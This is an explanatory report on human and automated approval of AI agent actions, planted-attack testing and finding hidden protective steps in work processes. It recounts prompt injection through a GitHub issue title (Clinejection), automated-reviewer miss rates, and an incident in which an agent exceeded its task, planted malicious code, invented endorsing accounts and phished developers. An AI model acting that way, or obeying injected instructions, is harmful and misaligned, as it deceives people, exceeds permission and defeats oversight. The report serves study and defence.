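The reviewer alone stopped 89.0% of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both the person and the reviewer would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. An organization that kept all the prompts as a second barrier would interrupt its programmers hundreds of times a day to stop six more commands.

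The testers did not provide the protection of an independent second check, such as a second signature on a payment. They stopped 137 (about 15%) of the 937 commands that the software reviewer also stopped, but only six (about 5%) of the 116 that it missed. The commands that were hard for the software to recognize were apparently hard for people too. The testers also refused too few requests to add much to any other check. Even if their mistakes had been independent of the software's, they would have caught only about 16 of the 116 missed commands, raising the total caught to 90.5%.

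### How far the result reaches

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they could not lose their own files by making a mistake. They may have been less careful than a programmer whose own work was at risk, or more careful because they knew somebody was watching. Each tester faced only one planted command, and all the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic also makes the product, and it published the figures to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default for most subscribers.

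The study's catch rates also leave out harmless commands that the reviewer would have blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. The rate was that low because a slower second stage rechecks whatever a quick first stage flags as doubtful. The first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, which would have brought back much of the old annoyance.

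But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee had asked for, such as deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. The first stage missed 6.6% of these, and both stages together missed 17%. With only 52 cases, the true rate for the two stages together could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. An attentive user has an advantage here because they know what they meant by the request. Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee refused the action at the time.

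Anthropic called switching to the reviewer "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully. The planted test suggests that few people do.

Evidence from real work also favors automated review, but it is weaker than the planted test. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions themselves contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated reviewer. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose automated review may have been doing different work.

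Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer with imitation attacks and shared some of them with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer in response. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improved reviewer also caught about half of the previously missed attacks that Apollo had not shared, so it had not simply learned the shared examples.

In another test, the security company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automated review, but this is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the latest Claude models fell for only 0.09% of attempts without it. The effect of automated review was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which, with full access, fell for 19% of the attacks without a reviewer and just under 6% with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.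 An automated reviewer can therefore stop many attacks that a model would otherwise carry out.

Anthropic still advises people to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones that customers depend on. That advice seems to conflict with a test in which people stopped few of the planted commands. One way to reconcile them is that a production change can be a rare, separate decision rather than one of dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which set out the whole approach before work starts, but only 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that they read plans, but not that they would catch a harmful one, since people often reject a plan because they prefer another design. The planted test covered only single commands, so how many dangerous production changes people would stop remains unmeasured.

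### What happens when people who are not programmers decide

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested permission designs on 113 Americans who work outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through the same day of 18 actions, including booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond it.

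One group decided on every action. In another, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the user. The last group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decided | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
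| User, every time | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model first, then user | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

Standing rules protected participants least in Yan's study, although they seem an obvious cure for approval fatigue. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran, participants had approved 133 at the prompt. People who strongly objected to a kind of action could have chosen "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. That cannot explain the whole gap, because the 39.6% figure already counts the actions that "never" rules stopped. The study compared whole systems, so it cannot show why the rules made people more permissive. After correction for the number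 of comparisons, only the gap between rules and deciding every time was statistically reliable. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so assignment was not fully random.

People in Yan's first group blocked more than half of the unrequested actions, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The tasks differed in ways that would help Yan's participants, who read plain descriptions, such as the price of the pass, instead of commands. They also saw only 18 prompts, more than a third of which should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens of safe ones.

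In the group where a model decided first, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, and users approved 46% of them. If the software had blocked every action the model flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 necessary actions. A person who can overrule the reviewer may therefore remove protection. In Anthropic's table, by contrast, adding a person could only stop more commands, because either the person or the reviewer could refuse.

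### Better prompts, and fewer of them

An approval prompt can also mislead by showing only one step of a longer process. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, but the request doesn't show that the agent filled the file with the full invoices several steps earlier.

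The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 approval requests each, half of them for actions the user had not allowed, for 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer saw requests in one of four designs. The simplest gave a short description of the action, and the next added exact details such as the file and recipient. The log design added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done. The summary design contained the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of what the action would do, for example that the attachment came from the full invoices.

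| Prompt design | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Hossain and colleagues estimate that a summary improves on a log by 7.9 percentage points, but their data are also consistent with no gain. The volunteers were unpaid, and half of all requests were bad, which would put people on guard, so the rates in daily work are probably worse.

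The better prompts also take about twice as long to answer. 100 short prompts would take 27 minutes and 100 summaries 55 minutes, at the median times in the table, and someone who finds the short ones intolerable will not put up with the long ones. A better prompt is practical only if it appears rarely, and software can help with that. The monitor behind the summaries detected 89.2% of violations in a separate test without people. When the researchers let it block actions by itself, the share of attacks that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with slightly worse results on legitimate tasks.

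Zhong and colleagues suggest having the user review an agent's work at the end. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has reviewed and accepted them. Until then, the agent can undo its own mistakes. In 11 tasks with hidden damage, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The tests did not address whether a user would spot the damage in a final review.

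A password leak cannot be undone, so YoloFS still asks for approval before an agent reads a sensitive file. Yet 98.1% of the programmers Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to approve requests that only read something. Most said they would never give an agent sensitive data, but they may not be able to tell from a read request that the file contains any.

### A student and two fake accounts

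Review of contributed code is a slower kind of approval. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, whose code is public, but it takes effect only when a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, accepts it. In the summer of 2026, this review held up against an AI agent that argued back.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. It had given them internet access and had the developers' safeguards against hacking switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions outside their task in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, one agent wrongly concluded that infecting an outside developer's project would get it into the target network, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world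 supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent proposed a change that contained hidden malicious code. It then invented people to endorse the change and emailed developers under false names, as The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* recounts.

AISI credits a human maintainer with catching and rejecting the code. SC Media, citing Reuters, reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted it first and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the change to hide the evidence and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing. A second account, also the agent's, said that it had reviewed the change and found it useful. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that it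 was malicious. The maintainer reached the same conclusion and closed the request. AISI has found no evidence of harm.

The two accounts' endorsements did not affect how the code behaved, and running it settled a question that the discussion had made less clear. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer for a similar reason. The endorsements also show how an agent can fake a second opinion. A maintainer may reasonably trust a change more when several users vouch for it, because faking that support used to take an attacker time and effort. An agent can do it during the discussion, so support from several strangers is weak evidence, particularly when their accounts are new.

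Maxie Reynolds, the social engineering specialist who commented on the Clorox calls, was struck by how strategically the agent tried to trick the student (Reuters report, carried by Carrier Management, 2026). GitHub, which hosted the project and the discussion, has suspended the fake accounts.

AISI warns against reading too much into one case. The models ran in a configuration that the public cannot buy, and in some runs faulty instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. AISI cannot say for certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. But it concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer's power to refuse was a deliberate control, but no rule required Demir, a student in Texas, to inspect the change. That inspection was closer to luck, like the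 misspelled word in the Bangladesh transfers.

### Cline and the agent that read every bug report

Cline, which makes an open-source coding tool of the same name, had the opposite result after it let an AI agent respond to bug reports from the public. GitHub users report bugs in a project by opening an *issue*, a public message with a title and a description. On December 21, 2025, Cline began using an agent based on Claude to read each new issue and write the first response, which saved its staff the work.

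Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) showed on a copy of the project that instructions hidden in an issue's title would make the agent run a stranger's code. From there an intruder could reach the credentials Cline used to publish new versions of its software. The agent had little formal authority to do more than read the project's code and reply to issues, but it worked inside the same build system as the publishing process.

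A person sorting Cline's issues would probably have found a title containing commands odd and closed the issue. Even a careless person would not have carried out those commands on a machine connected to the release system. Having staff read the issues was therefore an unintended security control between strangers' messages and that system. Anthropic's automated reviewer replaced a user's approvals, but it could compare the agent's actions with that user's instructions. Cline's agent took instructions from anyone who opened an issue, and no user was present to refuse a command.

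Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on January 1, 2026, and tried again three times over the next five weeks, including with a message to the chief executive. He received only an automatic ticket number, so he published his findings on February 9, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. Cline had automated its answers to ordinary bug reports, but a person had to handle the security report, which went unread for nearly all of the 39 days before Khan published. Khan also found suspicious failures in the publishing process between January 31 and February 3, so a reply within the first four weeks might have closed the hole before anyone used it.

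Cline then replaced its credentials, but in one case deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one working. On February 17 someone used it to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. Users were exposed for about eight hours, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The program itself was unchanged, but anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent that is not malicious. Cline says its code editor extensions were not affected.

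A blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. That is plausible, since the program had about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, according to a security company's report listed in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. But the number of downloads can exceed the number of machines, because one user or automated system can download a program many times.

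Nobody has identified the person responsible. The database records only that someone "reportedly exploited" the agent, and Khan presumes that whoever published the version used the flaw he found. The day after he made the flaw public, an anonymous correspondent wrote to him claiming to have working Cline credentials. The evidence is circumstantial, but Khan's explanation fits it better than any other proposed.

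Cline told Khan that a maintainer had to approve each production release and that this had reduced the exposure. But the credentials for its nightly test versions could also publish production versions, so the thief was able to bypass that approval. According to the security advisory reproduced by GitLab, Cline now publishes the program through its build system, which records where each release came from, instead of relying on a stored credential. Khan advised letting the agent read files and answer issues but removing its ability to run commands.

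## Finding the protective work in a process before an agent takes it over

Cline's staff kept strangers' commands away from its release system by reading bug reports themselves, and nobody seems to have noticed this protection until an agent took over the reading. An organization can look for such protection before it automates a task, but its ordinary records will be little help.

A hypothetical manufacturer has 3,000 suppliers, and about 300 of them a year ask it to pay future invoices into a different bank account. A clerk handles each request, usually in two days, and calls the supplier on the phone number already on file. The company plans to give the task to an AI agent that would finish in a minute.

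### Why the records do not show it

The clerk spends about 40 minutes on each request, or 200 hours a year, which costs $7,000 at $35 an hour. A manager can see that cost on a timesheet. Suppose the clerk's calls also stop one $60,000 fraud every five years. That protection is worth $12,000 a year, but the company's accounts don't show it. If an agent took over the work without making the calls, the company would probably save $7,000 a year for several years and then lose $60,000 at once.

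*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) describes the same imbalance in hospitals. When nothing goes wrong there is nothing to measure, so people who prevent accidents struggle to show that they have achieved anything. Managers know what a precaution costs but not what losses it prevented. When no accident follows, a precaution they paid for looks like a waste and one they skipped looks like a justified saving, which favors cutting precautions, especially in hard times.

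Some governments try to measure the fraud they prevent. The *Fraud Loss Measurement Framework* from the International Public Sector Fraud Forum, through which governments share methods against fraud, includes a way to calculate "preventative savings". Such a method could presumably credit the clerk for refusing a forged request, if somebody recorded the refusal. It probably could not count the thieves who never sent a form because they had heard that the company calls back.

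The people who count the savings may not bear the loss. Lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program collected fees on government-guaranteed loans. A milder version can happen inside one company, where the accounts department keeps the $7,000 in savings while the stolen $60,000 comes out of the purchasing budget. If the company insists that it has already paid, the supplier may bear the loss instead.

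Most of what the clerk does is also missing from the written procedure, which lists only two steps, checking that the form is complete and updating the record. Hollnagel and colleagues call the written version *work as imagined* and what people actually do *work as done*. The two differ because conditions keep changing and staff adjust to them. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, a study of how industrial accidents develop, Rasmussen (1997) adds that practically nobody follows instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by doing so. An AI agent built from the manufacturer's written procedure would follow it to the letter and omit the rest of the clerk's work, unless somebody told it what that work was.

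Unwritten habits are sometimes less safe than the written procedure. At Clorox's help desk, the procedure was sound, but staff allegedly ignored it. Hollnagel and colleagues accept that the same everyday adjustments produce both good and bad results, so anyone studying a clerk's work has to record the shortcuts as well as the extra care.

Rasmussen also explains why the shortcuts tend to accumulate. In his model, work has three boundaries. Crossing one leads to bankruptcy, another to an unbearable workload and the third to an accident. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff save effort to keep their workload bearable. Both pressures push work toward the accident boundary. People feel cost and effort every day, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident.

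Backup defenses make the third boundary harder to see, because breaching one of several defenses has no visible effect. Suppose the manufacturer also has a manager release every payment over $50,000. The clerk may stop calling familiar suppliers because the manager will look at the payment, while the manager releases it on the assumption that the clerk has called. Each can skip a check for years without consequence. Rasmussen found a similar pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a ferry off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. Different people had made decisions about the ship's equipment, loading, passenger numbers and schedule at different times, each trying to save money, and none of them could see the combined effect.

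Rasmussen worked backward from disasters, so his cases leave out firms that cut costs and stayed safe, and we can't tell from them how often cost cutting leads to harm. Unlike ferries and chemical plants, offices also face fraudsters who look for weak points, so they may get even less warning.

Rasmussen doubts that campaigns urging people to be more careful help for long, since they work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He recommends identifying the boundary explicitly and making it visible to the people who work near it. For an office process, that means that before anyone changes a step, someone writes down what it prevents.

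### Mapping the work as the clerk does it

The closest published method is the International Public Sector Fraud Forum's *Fraud Control Testing Framework* (2023). Officials using it map a process, look at it as a fraudster would, identify its controls and test them. The framework also warns that digital projects can weaken an organization's controls. It mainly covers testing controls that people already recognize, so the version below adds questions for finding unintended ones. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence.

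The first step is to watch the clerk handle ordinary requests and write down everything that happens. Hollnagel and colleagues advise managers to leave their desks and study frequent, uneventful work, because incidents are rare and give a poor picture of how a job normally goes right. Watching 20 requests would give an 88% chance of seeing a habit that occurs in one request in ten, but only an 18% chance if it occurs in one in a hundred, so observation will usually miss the clerk's rare refusals.

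| What the clerk does | Written down? | Protective effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that the form is complete | Yes | Almost none, since a thief can fill in a form |
| Retypes the supplier's address | Yes | None |
| Compares the form with old invoices | No | A person may notice something odd |
| Calls the number on file | No | The answer comes through a separate channel |
| Waits for the supplier to call back, often until the next day | No | A delay, with the real supplier already alerted |
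| Leaves the supplier out of payment runs until then | No | No money leaves during the delay |
| Mentions the change to whoever releases payments | No | A second person may object |
| Handles one request at a time | No | Limits volume |

The clerk performs two steps from the written procedure, which protect almost nothing, and six unwritten steps, which give the company some protection. An agent built from the procedure would keep the two written steps and omit the six unwritten ones.

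### Asking about refusals, and reading what the logs kept

An interview should follow the observation, but asking the clerk which steps are security controls would probably produce a short and misleading answer. The clerk's calls to suppliers work as a security control, but the clerk may have started making them only because suppliers often mistype their account numbers. Software can catch most typing errors, so a project team that heard this explanation would reasonably conclude that the agent doesn't need to call.

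A better question is when the clerk last refused a request, paused one or called somebody about it, and why. The clerk then has to recall an event instead of giving an opinion. The clerk might remember getting a form in March that gave a new phone number along with the new account, and calling the old number to find that the supplier's bookkeeper knew nothing about it. The clerk might also remember holding back a change because the supplier was in a dispute over a delivery, which has nothing to do with fraud. The people who handle the steps before and after the clerk's, such as whoever releases the payments, should get the same question.

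Staff have reason to exaggerate how much they prevent when their jobs are at risk, and to hide any shortcuts they take. The International Public Sector Fraud Forum advises testers to work with staff as partners, because those who run a scheme are best placed to identify its controls, and it says its tests are not meant to check individual employees' compliance. That should make staff more candid about shortcuts. The remedy for exaggeration is to ask staff for a particular attack that the step would stop, such as "A thief with access to the supplier's email can send the form but can't answer the supplier's phone." An answer like "It's good to have a human look at it" doesn't describe an attack.

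Logs help with cases the clerk has forgotten. The useful entries are refusals, exceptions and abandoned requests. Say the clerk completed 288 of last year's 300 requests to change a supplier's bank account. Nine of the other 12 requesters sent back a corrected form. The remaining three stopped replying after the clerk wrote that someone would call the number on file. That silence is suspicious because an honest supplier wants to be paid, although a supplier can also decide to keep its old account. Three such cases would justify calling those suppliers now to ask whether they made the requests.

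Many systems keep only completed changes. If the manufacturer's system does, the clerk should start recording refused and abandoned requests months before the agent takes over, because nobody can recover that information afterward.

### Making the step instant, free and endlessly repeatable

The right-hand column of the table comes from checking each step for the six protective effects, from making an attack harder to limiting its volume. Checking all six matters because people tend to stop at the first one they find. Someone who sees that the call verifies the supplier may not notice that the clerk's slowness also limits the volume of an attack. At 40 minutes each, false requests for all 3,000 suppliers would take the clerk 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and the clerk would surely raise the alarm on the first morning.

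The next question is what an attacker could do if the step took no time, cost nothing and allowed unlimited attempts. Starting from the attacker's opportunities can reveal an effect that the list of effects missed. In the manufacturer's case, each condition would help a thief in a different way.

If an agent changes a supplier's bank account as soon as it receives the form, a thief can send one form an hour before the weekly payment run and a second afterward to restore the old account. The record would look normal by the time the supplier complained. The agent's designers probably wouldn't think of the second form, because with a two-day process the trick would take most of a week and two phone calls.

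When attempts take almost no effort, a thief doesn't need to choose a target. One script can send a form in the name of every supplier whose details are public. Most of these forms would fail if the agent checked their tax numbers against the record, but suppliers print those numbers on invoices and some publish them.

A thief with unlimited attempts can change one detail of a form at a time to work out what the agent checks. The clerk who used to process these forms would have noticed the same form coming back with small changes.

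The exercise can also show that a step is safe to automate. If retyping the address became instant and free, no thief would gain anything, so the company can automate that step without further review. A search that found protection in every step would be useless, and managers with good reasons to want a faster process would soon stop supporting it.

A company can't do this for every form it processes. The Forum suggests starting with a few controls and simple methods. The obvious places to start are the steps after which money, access or an identity passes to somebody else.

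### An owner for every effect

Once the search has found an effect, somebody has to be responsible for it, or it will disappear in the next reorganization. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, found this gap in a much more closely watched setting. They used the published safety frameworks of leading AI developers, along with other public material, to model a typical company that uses AI coding agents internally. Four of the control actions in the model had no named person or team to carry them out, including pausing or restricting a system and reporting incidents. The companies may well have assigned these responsibilities internally without publishing them. But if documents written for outside scrutiny don't name who is responsible, a procedure for supplier forms probably doesn't either.

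Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix* is a simple table for recording ownership, with one row for each workflow in which an AI agent's mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row lists the agent's permissions, the accountable person, the points where a person can intervene, the remaining risk, and the events or date that will trigger a review of the decision. Zeltser ties accountability to a job title so that it passes to the next person who holds the post.

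The matrix also has a useful test for the supplier example. Zeltser separates actions that an agent can undo by itself from those it can't. Changing a bank account number is reversible, since the agent can put the old number back, but that doesn't mean the agent needs little supervision. In a similar case that Zeltser discusses, an agent grants somebody a permission. The agent can withdraw it later, but that doesn't undo what the person did in the meantime, so the row has to record the risk. For the manufacturer, the risk is that payments go to the new account before somebody restores the old one.

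The best owner for a protection is usually whoever would bear the loss if it failed, because that person has a reason to object when someone proposes removing it. At the manufacturer, the head of purchasing might be responsible for the call and the head of payments for the delay. If the loss would fall on suppliers or customers, nobody inside the company has that reason to object, so a senior manager has to assign an owner.

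*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for approving AI agents in organizations. Like Zeltser's method, it starts from what the agent may do. It calls for every technical control to have an owner and a defined behavior when it fails, which would suit the manufacturer. But because the process begins with the new agent's objectives, obligations and risks, a team could complete it carefully without asking what the clerk used to prevent. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions.

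### What existing methods see and miss

Organizations already use several methods that cover part of this search. The table shows how each would probably deal with the clerk.

| Method | What it examines | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Management of change | Whether a planned change is safe | Office work, and attackers |
| STPA | Actions that are wrong, missing or badly timed | Habits that nobody described to the analyst |
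| Threat modeling | How someone could attack the new design | What the old process stopped |
| Audit control lists | Whether recognized controls exist | Controls that are on no list |
| Sludge audits | What a process costs its users | Who else the burden stops |

*Management of change*, a practice from chemical plants, is the closest to what an organization needs because it requires an assessment before the change. The US rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, applies to processes that involve large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. According to the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), employers must consider a change's technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, how long it will last and who has to authorize it. They must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts.

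The rule exempts "replacements in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. A project team could easily call the manufacturer's agent a replacement in kind, since it accepts the same form and updates the same record. That description would match the written procedure but not the clerk's actual work.

The rule also covers some cuts in staff and budgets. *Management of Organizational Change* (2009), from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, gives the example of a maintenance budget cut that leads a plant to inspect its equipment less often, which requires an assessment. A change to administrative staff who have no role in operations or maintenance does not require one, so the clerk's job would fall outside the rule even at a chemical plant. This is sensible in a rule about explosions and toxic leaks, but an organization has to choose to apply the idea to its offices.

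Refineries in Washington State follow a stricter version. Since December 2024, the Washington Administrative Code's *Management of organizational change* (2023) has required a written team assessment before certain changes, including staff cuts and increases of 15% or more in employees' responsibilities. The rule applies if the change will last over 90 days and affects areas such as operations or maintenance. The assessment must include human factors, and a manager must certify it. Before the assessment, the refinery must make sure its job descriptions are accurate. An accurate description would have shown the clerk's phone call. However, Contra Costa Health, a county agency in California, notes that reorganizations also affect informal work, and that methods for reviewing them are less developed than those for technical changes.

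System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in complex systems. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. In one of their examples, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars rode on a ferry, the device disabled them, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived. Similarly, an agent that updates a supplier's record exactly as instructed could cause a loss even though no component is faulty.

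The analyst defines the losses to avoid, maps who controls what, looks for unsafe actions and then works out how they could happen. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists the ways an action can be unsafe. It may be dangerous to take it, not to take it, or to take it too early, too late or out of order, and a continuing action may stop too soon. These categories fit the bank change well. Updating the record is dangerous if the request is false. Failing to update it leaves an honest supplier unpaid. Updating it before the supplier has answered the phone is dangerous even if the request later proves genuine, because the company did not know that when it acted. Keeping the supplier out of the payment run is a continuing action, and ending it too soon releases the money.

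STPA's attention to timing makes it better suited than most methods to finding protective delays. Carlucci and colleagues used it on their model company and concluded that slow monitoring can make an otherwise valid safeguard useless, which is Schwartau's point about detection time. But the analyst draws the controls from what people describe, so the clerk's unwritten call would be missing unless the analyst had watched the clerk. Carlucci and colleagues therefore also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to study how ordinary variations in work can gradually weaken a safeguard. They warn that different analysts working from the same material would plausibly find different hazards.

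Safety engineers designed STPA mainly for accidents, which do not adapt to defenses. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that it applies equally well to security losses. It can identify a bad state, such as a record that points to a thief's account, but someone still has to imagine what the thief would try. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more hazards than older methods in every comparison, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, though, and most of the comparisons concern engineered systems. For one clerk's form, asking STPA's questions about a single action is probably enough.

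Threat modeling makes a company consider how a thief would attack a process. A session on the proposed agent would cover forged emails, commands hidden in the form and theft of the agent's credentials. It would leave out the clerk the agent replaces, who is not part of the new design. The simplest correction is to model the old process against the same thief first. Any attack that the clerk would stop and the agent would not reveals a protection the company is about to lose.

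Audit control lists are thorough only about the controls they include. Cuneo and colleagues cite one for AI in financial services with 230 control objectives. An auditor with such a list would ask whether the company has a procedure for changing bank details and whether staff follow it, and the manufacturer would pass by completing its forms. A list is more useful as a prompt. The International Public Sector Fraud Forum gives testers a catalog of controls to help them find the ones in a process, and going through it with the clerk might remind the clerk of the phone call.

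Of these methods, *sludge audits* are the most likely to lead an organization to remove the clerk's protection. Behavioral scientists use "sludge" for unjustified friction, and OECD's *Fixing frictions* describes how governments identify, measure and prevent it. According to the OECD, an audit measures the time and money people spend on a process and the psychological strain it causes them. One audit method comes from the state government of New South Wales, Australia, whose *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’* gives a long wait with no clear end as an example of sludge. A supplier's two-day wait to hear from the clerk fits that description.

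These audits recognize that some friction is justified. The NSW Government accepts extra steps that guard against error, misuse or ineligible applicants, and the Queensland Department of Education's *Got sludge* does not count secure logins or cooling-off periods after large purchases as sludge. But those protections have an obvious purpose. A delay that exists because one clerk is busy can also protect an organization, yet it looks unjustified to an auditor who asks only legitimate suppliers, and they would be right to complain about it.

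An organization can do a sludge audit and a search for unintended controls at the same time, because both require mapping the process by watching the same people. For each step, the auditor records how long it takes an honest supplier and who else it delays.

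## Measuring what a step catches before removing it

A company that has mapped its supplier process knows that the clerk's phone call protects it, but not how often the call catches a forged request. Real fraud is too rare to measure this quickly. A company that receives one forged request a month would need years to collect enough of them, and it would never count the ones that nobody noticed. It can find out sooner with planted tests, the imitation attacks that Anthropic used in its coding study.

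### Planted tests at airports and on the telephone

Airports have tested their baggage screeners with fake threats for more than twenty years. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. When a screener suspects a prohibited item, they press a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was not fake, staff search the bag.

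*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.2 million false images of prohibited items, shown to 728 screeners over four years at one European airport. The machines there added a false item to 2.9% of bags. To check whether screeners' scores on these images were meaningful, the researchers compared them with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners caught 79% of these. Those who did well on the false images also did better in the covert tests, so the scores do reflect some real detection ability.

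Screeners found the false images easier, however. By the last year and a half they were catching about 90% of them. They may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images, and the data don't show which. The second is a realistic worry. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners at an international airport rated about a third of such images as flawed or unrealistic. An airport whose screeners catch 90% of the false images should therefore expect them to miss more than one real weapon in ten.

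Researchers have also tested help desks by calling them. A thief who persuades a phone company to move a customer's number to a new SIM card receives that customer's calls and login codes. In 2019, for *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps*, Lee, Kaiser and colleagues opened ten prepaid accounts with each of five American carriers and used them for at least a week. Research assistants then called the support desks, said the SIM card seemed faulty, and asked to switch to a new one. They pretended to know only the customer's name and number, and when they could not answer a question, they gave a wrong answer or claimed to have forgotten.

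The carriers moved 39 of the 50 numbers, including all 30 at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. A caller generally had to pass only one check, even after failing several others, and a stranger could prepare for some of them. For example, AT&T usually accepted the details of the last payment, so anyone could buy a refill card, add it to the victim's account, and then quote that payment. At the two smaller carriers, Tracfone and US Mobile, the assistants could not answer any of the questions, but nine of their 20 calls succeeded anyway because the desk worker never verified the caller. As at Clorox's help desk, the software apparently allowed the change whether or not anyone had checked the caller. T-Mobile stopped accepting recent call records as proof after it saw the results.

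A catch rate can also change from year to year. In 2001 investigators posing as computer support staff called employees of the IRS, the American tax agency, and asked them to change their passwords to ones the callers suggested. According to Journal of Accountancy's *TIGTA: IRS Passwords at Risk* (2007), 71% did so. The share had roughly halved by the next test, but in 2007 it was back up to 60%, or 61 of 102 people, according to CBS News's *Official: IRS Computer Security Is Lax*. Only eight of the 102 reported the call. One good result therefore does not justify skipping later tests.

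Planted tests also work on paperwork checks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, invented people and applied for subsidized health insurance in their names. GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025) reports that all four applications from October 2024 were approved. The federal marketplace asked some of these applicants for documents, but their coverage began even though GAO sent none. Of 20 fictitious applicants for 2025, 18 still had coverage in September 2025, costing the government more than $10,000 a month.

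### How many tests are enough

GAO warns that its results cannot be generalized to all enrollees, and four applications are certainly too few to measure a catch rate. A simple rule gives the limit. If a step catches a share *q* of attacks, the chance that it misses all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The highest catch rate that is still reasonably compatible with no catches is the one that makes this chance 5%:

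(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*

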